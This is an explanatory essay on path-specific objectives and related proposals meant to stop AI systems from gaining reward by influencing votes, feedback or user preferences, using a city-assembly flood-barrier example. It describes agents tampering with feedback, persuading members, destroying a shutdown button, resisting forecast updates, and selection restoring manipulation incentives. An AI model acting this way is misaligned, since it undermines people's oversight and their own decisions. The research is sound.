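If support must stay at 50%, the AI can't let members hear about its work at all. Its best permitted option is to do the work and hide it, which is worth 7.5, while a neutral briefing without the work is worth only 7. The constraint can also make the AI campaign. If a newspaper article raises support to 60%, the AI has to talk members back down to 50%, even though it had nothing to do with the article. The path-specific objective doesn't have this fault, and neither does the penalty if the designers measure change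 from a default vote that takes the article into account.

Having no incentive to influence the vote is a weak safeguard when persuasion doesn't interfere with the AI's other work. An AI that could brief persuasively and still do the engineering would score 8 with either briefing. It would have no reason to prefer one, so its choice may depend on habits from earlier training. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) uses the term "impact incentive" for an agent's tendency to influence something, whether the influence earns reward or is a side effect. Cutting the path through the vote removes the instrumental control incentive but can leave an impact incentive.

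Designers could break such ties by adding a penalty to the path-specific objective. The penalty would again give the AI some reason to hide good work, but it could be much smaller than one that had to outweigh the whole gain from persuasion. Flaws in the penalty would also matter less, because an AI that got around it would still gain nothing through the vote.

### Earlier versions of the same cut

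Several earlier proposals hold part of the world at a value the agent's action can't change. Most of them protect the agent's reward function or its feedback. Farquhar and colleagues show that these are special cases of a path-specific objective.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a method meant to stop agents from interfering with the feedback they learn from. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks a supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating. If the action it carried out distorts the ratings, that action gets no special benefit, because the rating was for the other one. In an assembly, the AI would give members one briefing and ask them to rate another that it had only proposed.

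The guarantee holds only if a distortion raises or lowers every rating by the same amount, so that it cancels out when the agent compares actions. A briefing that taught members to admire similar briefings would violate this assumption. Uesato and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for many real settings.

They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. An ordinary agent tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes. Another agent was penalised using a tampering detector that had caught every case when tested on an ordinary agent. This agent learned to nudge the blocks a little at a time and tampered in 84% of episodes, which isn't meaningfully different from 78% given how much such agents varied between runs. An agent that learned from ratings of its own actions tampered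 in 18% of episodes, and the same agent with decoupled ratings tampered in 6%. An agent whose reward didn't depend on the blocks also disturbed them in 6%, presumably by accident. At least in this setting, removing the incentive to tamper worked far better than penalising tampering.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. Suppose an agent has to maximise whatever reward is written in an envelope an hour from now. It can write a reward that is easy to maximise and put it in the envelope itself. If it instead has to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope had the agent never been switched on, tampering is pointless. The paper calls a learning process uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the environment and not on the agent's actions. The paper also shows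 that designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by using the goal that the agent would have learned under a default policy.

In one experiment, an agent has to ask a parent whether to become a banker, which earns a reward of 10, or a doctor, which earns 1. Until it asks, it gives equal weight to both goals. When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoids asking and pursues the banker goal. An agent that uses the answer its mother would have given under the default policy goes straight for the doctor goal. An assembly's AI with an ordinary objective could have a similar reason to keep an awkward question away from the members.

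Armstrong and colleagues also show that keeping the average goal fixed isn't enough. In their example, a chess program will play white or black depending on a coin toss, and it is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can change its reward so that it is rewarded for losing instead. The chance that it ends up with a reward for a white victory is still one half, but switching raises its expected reward because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Proposition 1 avoids this problem because it holds the delicate state at its default for each value of $\epsilon$. An AI therefore gets no credit for changing the cases in which the assembly votes yes, even if the overall chance of a yes remains 50%.

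Everitt and colleagues propose a closely related method, the counterfactual reward, described earlier as a remedy for votes that set an AI's goal. They point out that an agent with this reward may still have an incentive to find out what that goal would have been without its influence, and in the worst case might interrogate the user to do so.

Other proposals use a present value instead of a hypothetical one. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a content recommender for the clicks predicted by a frozen model of the user's preferences. The recommender would still try to offer posts that the user likes, but changing the user's opinions wouldn't improve its score. Current-RF optimisation, described earlier, similarly uses the present reward function.

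| Proposal | What stays fixed in the score | At what value |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval (Uesato and colleagues) | The condition of the feedback channel | The one produced by a separate draw from the agent's own policy |
| Uninfluenceable learning (Armstrong and colleagues) | The goal the agent learns | The goal it would have learned under a default policy |
| Counterfactual reward (Everitt and colleagues) | The reward function | The one it would have had under a fixed, safe policy |
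| Frozen preference model (Everitt and colleagues) | The user's preferences | Those in the model when the designers froze it |
| Current-RF optimisation (Everitt and colleagues) | The reward function | The one in force when the agent decides |
| Path-specific objective for the assembly | The vote | The vote after a neutral briefing |

In 2016, Taylor proposed a more general rule for ignoring effects through a chosen channel, mostly for single decisions. Farquhar and colleagues extend it to many steps, in which the delicate state and the rest of the world can affect each other. The assembly example requires this extension because the vote decides whether there is a barrier. The path-specific objective cuts the causal arrows into the vote but keeps those out of it. In the calculation, a default yes vote still leads to a barrier, and good engineering still makes that barrier worth more.

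## Forecasting the vote that would have happened without the AI

The scores for the assembly's AI have all used a default vote that comes out yes half the time. Designers of a real system would have to forecast that vote, and they could get it wrong. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to fill in the default, and all three remove the AI's incentive to influence the vote even when the forecast is inaccurate. A bad forecast does make the AI's other work worse, because the AI prepares for the wrong result. The incentive returns only if the AI can affect the forecast, for example because the designers took it from a poll held after the briefing.

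### Clerks, polls or the last vote

Farquhar and colleagues consider a policy baseline the most principled method. Designers choose a policy they trust, work out how the delicate state would evolve if the AI followed it, and put the result into the score. For an assembly, an obvious policy is to write the paper its own clerks would have written.

This baseline responds to events. If the river flooded a week before the vote, the clerks would mention it and the forecast would change. It also gives "without the AI" a definite meaning that members can inspect and object to. A baseline is harder to find for content recommenders. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tries to estimate how people's preferences would develop naturally. The ideal baseline would be users who could take in all the available content and fully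 control how their own tastes changed. No such users exist, so the paper uses users who are shown random items. An assembly doesn't need to rely on random documents, which would make a poor briefing, because clerks briefed assemblies long before AI systems did.

Designers need a model of the assembly good enough to predict how members would vote after reading the clerks' paper, which they never received. The clerks aren't neutral either, since somebody decides which cost estimate goes on the first page. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that no system that structures people's interactions is neutral. A slant in the clerks' paper shifts the default vote, but it gives the AI no reason to add its own slant.

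A state baseline doesn't use the briefing. Designers start from the present state and apply a rule for how it usually changes, which for a vote could be a polling trend. Suppose 46% of members backed the barrier at the last vote, and polls of members since then have shown support growing by one percentage point a month. Five months after that vote, the rule gives 51%. This takes little work, and it works as long as opinion keeps following the trend, but it misses the effect of any event that the polls don't yet reflect. The wording and order of poll questions also change the answers, and Kanwal and Tran describe asking people for their preferences as an intervention in how those preferences form.

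The simplest option is to hold the state fixed and use the last vote. This requires no model, and nobody can dispute the record. Farquhar and colleagues recommend a fixed state when designers can record it and expect it to change little. Carroll and colleagues call their own version, which uses people's initial preferences, "very crude", since people change their minds without anyone manipulating them. For example, an assembly might vote differently after an election or after the price of steel doubles. A new question has no last vote to use. If the vote stays fixed for years, it ties the AI to the old preferences of members who may have left.

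In a simulated recommender, Farquhar and colleagues found that the three baselines performed about equally well, with the policy baseline slightly ahead. None of them added more than 15% to the training time. But the researchers knew how the simulated users' tastes changed, because the simulation specified it. Forecasters of real votes have no such specification, and their methods can easily disagree. Suppose the clerks' paper would have reported a rise in costs, so the policy baseline puts support at 49%. The trend gives 51%, and the last vote gives 46%.

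### A two-point error under majority rule

These figures look close, but they can lead the AI to do different work. Suppose each forecast of support has a standard error of 2 percentage points, so that about two times in three the true figure lies within 2 points of it. If errors follow the usual bell curve, a forecast of $s$ per cent gives the following chance of a majority:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \Phi\left(\frac{s-50}{2}\right),$$

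where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A forecast of 51% means a 69% chance of a yes, and a forecast of 49% means a 31% chance.

Now suppose the AI has time for one job. It can prepare work that needs a barrier, which is worth 2 if the city builds one, or repair the old levees, which is worth 2 if the city doesn't. Otherwise, the job it chose is worth nothing.

| Source of the default | Forecast support | Chance of a yes in the score | Barrier work | Levee repairs |
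|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polling trend | 51% | 69% | 1.38 | 0.62 |
| Clerks' briefing | 49% | 31% | 0.62 | 1.38 |
| Last vote, repeated exactly | 46% | 0% | 0 | 2 |

An error of 2 points, or two members in a chamber of 100, therefore flips the agent's choice. If the correct probability was 69% and the designers entered 31%, the agent repairs the levees and gives up 0.76 on average.

The sensitivity comes from the majority rule, which turns a small difference in support into a large difference in what gets built. If the city built a barrier in proportion to its support, the two jobs would score 1.02 and 0.98 at 51%. The agent could still pick the wrong one, but the mistake would lower the score by only 0.04. Under majority rule, confusing two forecasts is harmful only when the vote is close. Forecasts of 60% and 58% both mean a practically certain yes, so confusing them does no harm. A better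 pollster reduces the number of mistakes but doesn't remove the sensitivity. With a standard error of 1 point, forecasts of 51% and 49% still give 84% and 16% chances of a yes vote.

Designers can limit the damage by using the forecast probability in the score instead of the most likely result. Rounding 51% up to a certain yes would make barrier work worth 2 and levee repairs worth nothing, which overstates how certain the forecast is. Designers can also give the AI the option of doing work that is useful either way. If clearing the drains is worth 1.4 whatever the assembly decides, the AI will do that whether the forecast is 51% or 49%.

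There is some evidence on how well a learned model can make such forecasts, though it comes from simulations. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on 7,500 simulated user histories and used it to estimate how different recommenders would score on a measure that combined engagement with staying close to people's initial and natural preferences. Because the users were simulated, they could also calculate the true scores. A recommender trained only for long-term engagement scored 6.33, but the model estimated 8.91. One also penalised for shifting preferences scored 16.05, and the model estimated 14.87. The model ranked the two correctly but got the levels wrong, and its larger error was to overestimate the recommender that shifted preferences more. A correct ranking is enough to choose between two recommenders, but the result of a majority vote depends on whether the share of votes is above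 or below 50%, so the level matters too.

### When the AI has been briefing members for years

All three baselines become harder to use once the AI is part of public debate. Suppose it has briefed members for ten years. The last vote followed one of its briefings, the people answering the polls have read its summaries, and the assembly hasn't voted on a clerks' paper in that time.

Carroll and colleagues separate two questions: how people's preferences would develop from now on under a different system, and what their preferences would have been if that system had been in place from the start. No dataset contains the answer to the second question, so they estimate it in two steps. They train one model to infer a user's initial preferences from later behaviour, and another to predict how those preferences would have developed under the alternative system. This method recovers only a guess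 at the initial preferences and loses the rest of the person's state of mind. It also becomes less reliable when the alternative differs a lot from the systems that produced the data.

A path-specific objective replaces only the AI's present decision with a default action, so the designers have to forecast how today's members would vote next week after reading a clerks' paper. They don't have to reconstruct the past ten years without the AI. But the forecast then includes any effect the earlier briefings had on those members. If ten years of briefings accidentally moved support from 45% to 55%, the forecast starts from 55%.

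The forecasters also need some record of how members react to briefings from clerks. Carroll and colleagues are more hopeful about forecasts when the historical data come from many different systems. A city could keep collecting such data by having clerks brief members on a randomly chosen tenth of votes. The data would accumulate slowly, since an assembly with forty votes a year would get four observations, each about a different subject, but the forecasters could still test their predictions against them.

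Other AI systems complicate the forecast further. If a hundred copies of the same system advise members and residents, setting one copy's action to its default removes only that copy's briefing. The forecast then describes a vote in which the other ninety-nine copies are still advising people.

### Planning for a vote that won't happen

Even a perfect forecast of the default vote can lead the AI to plan badly, because the members will hold a different one.

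Suppose the AI has to send its briefing and decide whether to order steel at the same time. The order scores 4 if the assembly votes yes and −3 if it votes no. At the default 50% chance of a yes, the expected score is $0.5 \times 4 - 0.5 \times 3 = 0.5$, so the AI places the order. But the briefing contains a frank page about the noise of the pumps, which cuts the real chance of a yes to 30%. The order's actual expected score is therefore $0.3 \times 4 - 0.7 \times 3 = -0.9$.

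Even if the AI predicts all this correctly, it orders the steel, because its score doesn't count the briefing's effect on the vote. Members would have good reason to be puzzled by an AI that spends the city's money on a barrier it expects them to reject.

The AI can also reject an order that it should place. Suppose an order gains the city 3 after a yes vote and loses it 4 after a no vote. It scores −0.5 at the default, so the AI turns it down. If the AI's briefing has raised the real chance of a yes to 80%, the city misses an expected gain of 1.6.

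Designers can often avoid this by separating the decisions. If the AI sends the briefing first and considers the order a week later, the briefing's effect on members is already part of the actual state. A new forecast then puts the chance of a yes at 30%, so the AI doesn't order the steel. Updating the forecast doesn't reward manipulation, because the briefing was still scored with every later vote held at its default. Farquhar and colleagues criticise a 2020 method by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike for not updating its comparison at each new decision, and they blame this for its poor performance over many steps.

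Separation isn't always possible. The steel price may expire before members have read the briefing, or the AI may be building and talking to members at the same time. In those cases, the designers could require a person to approve any commitment that is useful only if the vote goes one way.

### What experiments can reveal

In the original assembly example, a city could replace forecasts with trials, because the briefing and the engineering affect the reward by separate routes. The city can have its clerks brief the members while the AI does the engineering, repeat this for many projects, and average the results. That average is the path-specific score for the engineering, even if the AI would otherwise have briefed the members persuasively. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) treats this idea generally. It splits a treatment into separate components, one for each arrow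 that leaves it, and shows when setting the components differently gives the path-specific effect.

The approach fails when something the AI changes affects the reward both through the vote and in another way, as the promenade on the first stage of the barrier does. To score the promenade, the designers need members to vote on the first stage that ordinary work would have produced, while the city enjoys the first stage with the promenade. No trial can meet both conditions, because the members and the city share the same riverbank.

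Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, turned this into an exact test. Experiments cannot determine the effect along the chosen paths if there is a variable $W$ with all of the following:

- a path from the action to $W$ that the designers count
- a path from $W$ to the reward that they count
- another path from $W$ to the reward that they have cut.

Avin and colleagues call $W$ a recanting witness because it behaves as if the action had one value along one path and another value along the other. If there is no recanting witness, experiments can determine the effect, as long as no hidden factor influences two of the variables.

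Their example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics, so researchers can't measure what AZT would do if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Headaches affect survival only through the painkillers, so researchers can measure the equivalent effect for painkillers.

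Farquhar and colleagues cite this result but appear to reverse it. They say an effect is unidentifiable when there is no such variable, but then give a variable of this kind as their example. The 2005 paper's version is the one to follow, and *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) repeats it.

To prove the negative half, Avin and colleagues construct two models that agree in every experiment and disagree about the effect. Their construction carries over to the barrier. Suppose the AI can build the first stage by the ordinary method or by a cheap one that saves 5 points. The stage turns out sound or leaky, depending on the method and on the ground. There are three equally common kinds of ground, and nobody can tell them apart. Members fund the second stage if the first is sound. The second stage is worth 9 if it stands on a sound first stage, and nothing otherwise. Two different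 accounts of the ground are possible:

| Ground | Account A: ordinary | Account A: cheap | Account B: ordinary | Account B: cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind 1 | Leaky | Sound | Sound | Sound |
| Kind 2 | Sound | Leaky | Sound | Leaky |
| Kind 3 | Sound | Leaky | Leaky | Leaky |

Under either account, the stage is sound two thirds of the time with the ordinary method and one third of the time with the cheap method. The city could build at a thousand sites without finding out which account is true, because it can't build the same stage on the same site both ways.

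The ordinary method is the default and scores $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 9 = 6$. For the cheap method, the vote must follow the ordinary stage while the value follows the cheap one, so the second stage counts only on ground where both methods work. Under account A, they never work on the same ground, and the cheap method scores 5. Under account B, both work on one kind of ground in three, and the cheap method scores $5 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 9 = 8$. The ordinary method is therefore the right choice under account A and the cheap method under account B, but no trial can show which account is true.

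Statisticians still face this problem. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) describes the same contradiction, in which one variable must behave as though the treatment had two values at once. It concludes that such effects generally can't be estimated without stronger assumptions.

The city could assume independence between hypothetical worlds. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) uses assumptions of this type to identify an effect along a single path. Success with one method would then be independent of success with the other, so both would work on $\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{2}{9}$ of sites, and the cheap method would score 7. The AI would therefore use the cheap method, which is the wrong choice if account A is true. The city cannot test the assumption because it never observes both results at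 the same site.

Avin and colleagues note that the problem doesn't arise in linear models, because each path contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others. A majority vote is far from linear, since a rise in support from 30% to 49% doesn't change the outcome, but a further rise past 50% means the city builds a barrier.

Designers can sometimes manage with a range for the score. Farquhar and colleagues mention that milder assumptions may give bounds, and in this example the trial results alone place the score between 5 and 8. If the AI had another option worth 9, it could safely take that one. But the range doesn't settle the choice between the cheap method and the ordinary one, because 6 lies inside it.

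A simulation like the one described earlier gives a definite score, but its designers have to build in either account A or account B, and the simulation can match every trial the city has run even if they chose the wrong account.

### Taking the default from the agent's own behaviour

The problem with the steel order arose because the default briefing differed from the one the AI sent. Jessica Taylor's *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), which formalises an idea of Chris Olah's, removes that difference by taking the default from the agent's own policy.

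Let $d$ be the probabilities with which the agent actually chooses its actions, and let $d'$ be some alternative. The protected variable $B$, such as the vote, responds to $d$. Everything else responds to $d'$. The alternative is then worth

$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}[U(C)],$$

where $C$ is the outcome and $U$ its value, $A$ is drawn from $d$ and $A'$ from $d'$, $B$ follows $P(B \mid do(A))$, and $C$ follows $P(C \mid do(A'), do(B))$. The notation $do(A)$ means that someone sets the action to $A$. Taylor calls $d$ optimal if no alternative has a higher value while $B$ keeps responding to $d$.

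In the steel example, an AI whose real briefing cuts the chance of a yes to 30% now uses 30% as its default. The order scores −0.9, so the AI doesn't place it. The AI still gets no credit for persuasion. If it currently persuades, the default is 80% for every option, so persuasion scores 8.8 and better engineering scores $0.8 \times 12 + 0.2 \times 4 = 10.4$. The AI switches to engineering, the default falls to 50%, and engineering still scores higher, 8 to 7.

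A gap remains when the AI can both persuade and do the engineering. An AI that does both scores 10.4 using its own default, while one that does the engineering and briefs neutrally scores 8 using its own. Neither can raise its score by changing its briefing, but a developer who trained several versions and kept the highest-scoring one would keep the one that persuades.

The requirement that the default match the agent's behaviour can also have strange results. Taylor illustrates this with a game about a shutdown button. If nobody presses the button, the AI's utility is the number of paperclips it makes. If somebody presses it, the utility rewards shutting down:

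| Action | What happens to the button | Utility if not pressed | Utility if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | Not pressed | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Pressed | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Humans press it | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | Not pressed | 9 | 0 |

An ordinary agent destroys the button and gets 9. Under Taylor's rule, destroying it is never best, because with the button held unpressed, making 10 paperclips is better. But making 10 paperclips causes humans to press the button, and with the button held pressed, shutting down is better. If the agent shuts down, nobody presses the button, and making paperclips is better again, so neither choice is stable. It isn't stable for the agent to press the button itself either, because shutting down at once is then worth 10 instead of 5.

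The only solution is to randomise. If the agent makes paperclips half the time and shuts down half the time, humans have a 50% chance of pressing the button, and both actions score 5. Taylor shows that a solution of this type always exists. In this game, though, the agent's real utility is zero, because humans press the button whenever it makes paperclips and don't press it whenever it shuts down.

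When the agent acts over several steps, even finding the solution is difficult. In a ten-step version, humans press the button once the agent has made eight paperclips. Taylor proposed that the agent make seven paperclips half the time and eight the other half, then shut down, for a score of 5. Commenters noticed that it could score 6 by making eight, checking the button and continuing if nobody had pressed it. One of them calculated that the agent should shut down at once with probability 4/9 and otherwise make paperclips until the button is pressed. This policy scores about 5.6 by the agent's own measure, but its real average is about 1.1.

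Another comment raised an objection that matters more for votes. In its example, an AI sees the result of a fair coin flip, then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Someone presses a button if the coin came up heads. A paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 2 if it isn't, and everything else is worth nothing. A sensible AI makes a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, for an average of 2.5. But Taylor's rule draws the button press separately from the coin flip the AI saw, so the AI treats the chance of a press as 50% however the coin landed. It therefore always makes paperclips and averages 1.5. An assembly's AI with the same fault could read in the news that the largest party will vote no, and still act as though either result were equally likely.

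Farquhar and colleagues' version avoids this fault when the sign appears before the AI decides, because they forecast the default from the actual state at that moment, which includes both the coin and the newspaper. Designers lose this advantage if they use a polling rule that leaves out the news, or a vote fixed last spring.

A related proposal, *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, takes the default from a separate set of action probabilities fixed in advance, which makes it close to a policy baseline. One objection in the comments is that these probabilities may have little to do with what the AI does. If they describe random actions, and random actions would never lead anyone to press a shutdown button, the AI acts on the assumption that nobody will press it and has no reason to check. If a city's default vote is almost certain to be yes, the city should send the actual result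 to its AI rather than rely on the AI to look it up, and should stop any work that the members have rejected.

Another commenter suggested updating the forecast with new evidence. Someone warned in reply that the AI might try to prevent this, because by its present forecast, a later version with a different forecast would be planning for the wrong result. Designers should therefore keep the forecast somewhere the AI can't edit it.

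One objection is that an AI could exploit the note's formula with a lottery ticket. The formula fixes the chance that the button is pressed, but it calculates the value of a press only from cases where the button was pressed, and the value of no press only from cases where it wasn't. An AI could buy a ticket and arrange for someone to press the button if it loses, so that it has won in every case without a press. In the assembly, the AI could gamble the city's reserves and make sure that members vote no whenever the gamble fails, so that every yes vote follows a win. A path-specific objective avoids this if the designers enter the default vote in every simulated run, whether or not the gamble succeeded. If they instead sort finished runs by how the assembly voted and average the ones that ended in a yes, the AI would again benefit from the gamble.

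## Checking whether votes still move: simulations and side effects

Even if the designers get the score exactly right, the AI they train can still influence votes. Its briefings reach the members as before, and the path-specific objective only removes the reward for swaying them. Designers therefore have to check what the finished system does, and several simulations show what can go wrong.

### An agent that benefits from accidents

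Farquhar and colleagues first tested their method in the game described earlier, in which an agent can take a long path worth 1 or barge a person into the river to open a short path worth 10. For comparison, they also worked out what each agent would earn with a penalty of 11 for barging:

| Agent | Behaviour | Ordinary return | Return with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary objective | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
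| Path-specific objective | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific objective, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Takes the long path, or the short one after barging by accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

In the last row, accidents raise the ordinary return by 0.43 and lower the penalised return by 0.1. Somebody who watched only the ordinary return would think the clumsier agent was better. A city could make the same mistake if its AI occasionally wrote a persuasive briefing by accident and then made good use of the extra yes votes, because the city's results would improve on the designers' scale.

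Farquhar and colleagues judge the agent by how often it barges. They don't fault it for taking the short path after an accident, since that path then earns more than the long one, even with the penalty. If the agent picks its random actions evenly, it barges by accident on about one step in thirty, however much the short path is worth. An ordinary agent barges when the short path's reward is 10 and stops barging when that reward is lower than the long path's. So one way to tell deliberate barging from accidental barging is to change the reward and see whether the agent's rate of barging changes too.

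### Drift without an incentive

The second test used a content-recommendation simulation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). Farquhar and colleagues' version has ten types of user and ten types of article. Small neural networks recommend articles and receive a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more loyal and turn up more often, and users become more interested in the topics they see. After every ten steps, copies of the most successful recommenders replace the least successful ones. The researchers did 100 runs of 2,000 steps each.

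The incentive to change people's tastes comes from the replacement step. Each network learns only to predict immediate clicks, but a network whose users have become predictable scores better ten steps later and gets copied. Farquhar and colleagues therefore cut the path at this step by comparing the recommenders as if users' preferences had followed a default course, such as staying unchanged.

Preferences drifted more slowly with the cut than without it, and the recommenders predicted clicks about as accurately. Loyalty, which the researchers had chosen not to protect, changed as much as before. Preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random, because these users come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender speeds up the drift by repeatedly showing people the same topic, whether or not it gains anything from the change.

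The cut therefore looks good compared with an ordinary recommender, but less good compared with users whose tastes don't change. Farquhar and colleagues also couldn't say how much drift would have been acceptable, because they had no account of what users' preferences ought to be. Designers checking a vote would have the same difficulty deciding how much drift to accept.

### How selection can restore the incentive

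Krueger and colleagues' experiments show how easily an incentive can return after designers think they have removed it. In one, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers trained it on the present round only, so it should defect. They wanted it to defect because a learner that ignores the future has no reason to change its surroundings for later benefit.

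Learners trained this way almost always defected. The researchers then ran many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often came to cooperate. Each one still learned only from the present round, but the selection between them rewarded investment in the future.

Developers often choose between versions of an AI. Suppose a company supplies its AI to twenty cities and each year copies the version whose city did best. All the versions do the better engineering from the assembly example. Some happen to brief neutrally, which gives their cities an average of 8, and others brief persuasively, which gives 10.4. The path-specific score is 8 for both, so training favours neither. But a company that chooses by the cities' actual results will pick the persuasive versions, and after a few years every city will have one. To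 avoid this, the company has to use the path-specific score both to train versions and to choose between them.

Krueger and colleagues tried a different remedy, context swapping. They moved each learner to a new copy of the environment at every step, so that any later benefit of its actions went to another learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level without selection, although it stayed as high as 20% with ten learners and selection after every step.

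Swapping didn't work in the content-recommendation simulation. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the test and found that swapping reduced the drift at first, because the constant changes slowed learning. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and the drift increased. Someone who stopped the experiment early would have wrongly concluded that swapping worked.

A weak system can also pass a test that a stronger one would fail. In Krueger and colleagues' original simulation, selection increased the drift only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, and reduced it among less accurate ones. If a city's AI shows no sign of campaigning, it may not be good enough at campaigning yet, so the city should repeat the check when it installs a better model.

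### Penalising the drift

A cut does not prevent influence that earns no reward. Carroll and colleagues instead measured how far a recommender shifted its users' preferences and penalised it for the shift. They simulated users who start with similar preferences and choose less randomly when their preferences are in certain regions. A recommender can earn more engagement by shifting users' preferences into those regions.

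Besides engagement, the researchers calculated how engaging the same recommendations would have been to users who had kept their initial preferences, and to users whose preferences had developed under random recommendations:

| Recommender | Engagement | With initial preferences | With preferences formed under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
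| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises long-term engagement, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender led its users to choose things that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. That influence was intended, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they set up the simulation so that the recommender would act on its incentive to change users. The first row is more worrying for anyone relying on a cut. That recommender optimized only for the next choice, so it wasn't planning to change its users, but their preferences still moved a long way from where they began.

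The penalty kept users much closer to their starting point but reduced engagement by about 30%. Its advantage in the last two columns is partly built in, because the researchers trained the recommender on those same measures. The penalty also doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Carroll and colleagues accept this limitation for the sake of caution, but it is a serious drawback in an assembly, where members are supposed to change their minds sometimes.

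### When a protected and an unprotected variable move together

In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner sometimes cooperated even without any selection. Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning, a method in which the learner estimates the value of each action from experience, and had the learner count only the present reward. In three runs out of five, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. A learner that cooperates now has usually cooperated in the previous round too, so it wrongly credited its current cooperation with the point earned by cooperating in the previous round.

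A path-specific objective can fail in a similar way. Farquhar and colleagues warn that an agent may systematically influence a delicate state even with no incentive to do so, if that state and the reward are statistically dependent. Critics of an earlier version of the cut illustrated the problem with a mobile game.

An AI in this game chooses opponents for new players, and its reward is the money those players then spend. If a strong opponent wins with an expensive weapon, the new player overrates the weapon and buys it. To prevent this, the designers score each match as if the player still had their original ranking of the weapons, in which the expensive weapon is no better than a cheap sword.

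This works if the expensive weapon is a flashy sword. The player learns the same sword-fighting skills from either match, so only the ranking differs. With the ranking held at its original value, the player would buy the cheaper sword, so the AI gains nothing from showing off the flashy one.

Suppose the expensive weapon is a mace. A player who loses to a mace overrates maces but also learns how to fight with one, and the designers haven't protected that knowledge. To score the match, the AI needs to predict what a player would buy if they had learned about maces but still ranked the two weapons equally. Its data contain no such player. A model in which the ranking decides what people buy fits the data just as well as one in which knowledge does. Under the second model, the cut changes nothing, and the AI keeps pushing the mace.

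The same could happen in the city if the designers learn their scoring model from past records. Suppose the works department drafts contracts whenever it expects a yes vote, and its predictions have always been right. In the records, contracts and yes votes then always appear together, followed by a finished project. A model that credits the vote for the project scores the persuasive briefing at 7, below the 8 for better engineering, but a model that credits the contracts, which the designers left unprotected, scores it at 8.8. If the model divides the credit, the AI goes back to persuading once the contracts get more than five ninths of the credit.

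Here the designers can fix the model by hand because they know that only a vote can authorise a barrier. This would be harder with informal effects. A briefing that wins members over may also make residents more cooperative, and no law determines how much of a project's success comes from members' support and how much from residents' cooperation.

Defenders of the approach reply that the cut removes only the incentive to use the protected variable as a means, and was never meant to keep that variable from changing. The terminology came to reflect this. Carey and colleagues had written of a "control incentive", which Everitt and colleagues later called an "instrumental control incentive". The distinction is sound, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because in the mace example the AI picks the same opponent that a manipulator would pick, and for the same extra money.

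Another reply is to add the missing variable to the diagram and hold it at its default too. If the score leaves out what the player learned about maces, the mace match no longer scores higher. But each added variable loses some of the AI's useful work, in this case teaching people to play. Designers who kept adding variables would eventually have an AI that does no better than choosing opponents at random. They also have to think of a variable before they can add it. In the city, holding the contracts at their default would lose very little useful work, but holding everything members know about flooding at its default would lose a great deal.

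Carey uses the notion of an impact incentive, which covers all of these cases, including the mace match, however one describes the AI's motive, and the recommender that changes tastes merely by being accurate. The impact is what matters to a member of the assembly. The designers also need to know which kind of influence they are dealing with, because a better-designed score can remove an incentive but won't correct a slant that the score doesn't reward.

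### Whether votes are stable

A cut is enough by itself only if the vote is stable. Farquhar and colleagues expect political preferences to be fairly stable because they already withstand competing pressures, but they also note that the content a person finds most interesting might happen to radicalise them. A system that only tried to be interesting would then radicalise people.

A milder side effect could occur in an assembly. Suppose the designers reward the AI for briefings that members finish reading, and members are more likely to finish one that opens with the story of a flooded family. The AI learns to open with the story, and support for the barrier rises, although the AI is not rewarded for the extra votes.

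The argument from competing pressures is strongest when the AI is one of many influences on members. It is weaker if the AI writes the only document that every member reads, and weaker still if the parties on both sides use the same model to prepare their speeches. A claim could also gain support because an AI repeats it, even if the AI does so for no particular reason. Krueger and colleagues cite research on the illusory truth effect, in which people judge a fake news story to be more accurate if they have seen it before.

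Results can change even if opinions are stable, because majority rule magnifies small shifts when a vote is close. In the earlier forecasting example, an accidental slant worth one point would raise the chance of a yes from 50% to 69%. An assembly that holds five very close votes a year would decide about one of them differently because of such a slant. Slants from many independent advisers might cancel out, but the same model will tend to lean the same way every time.

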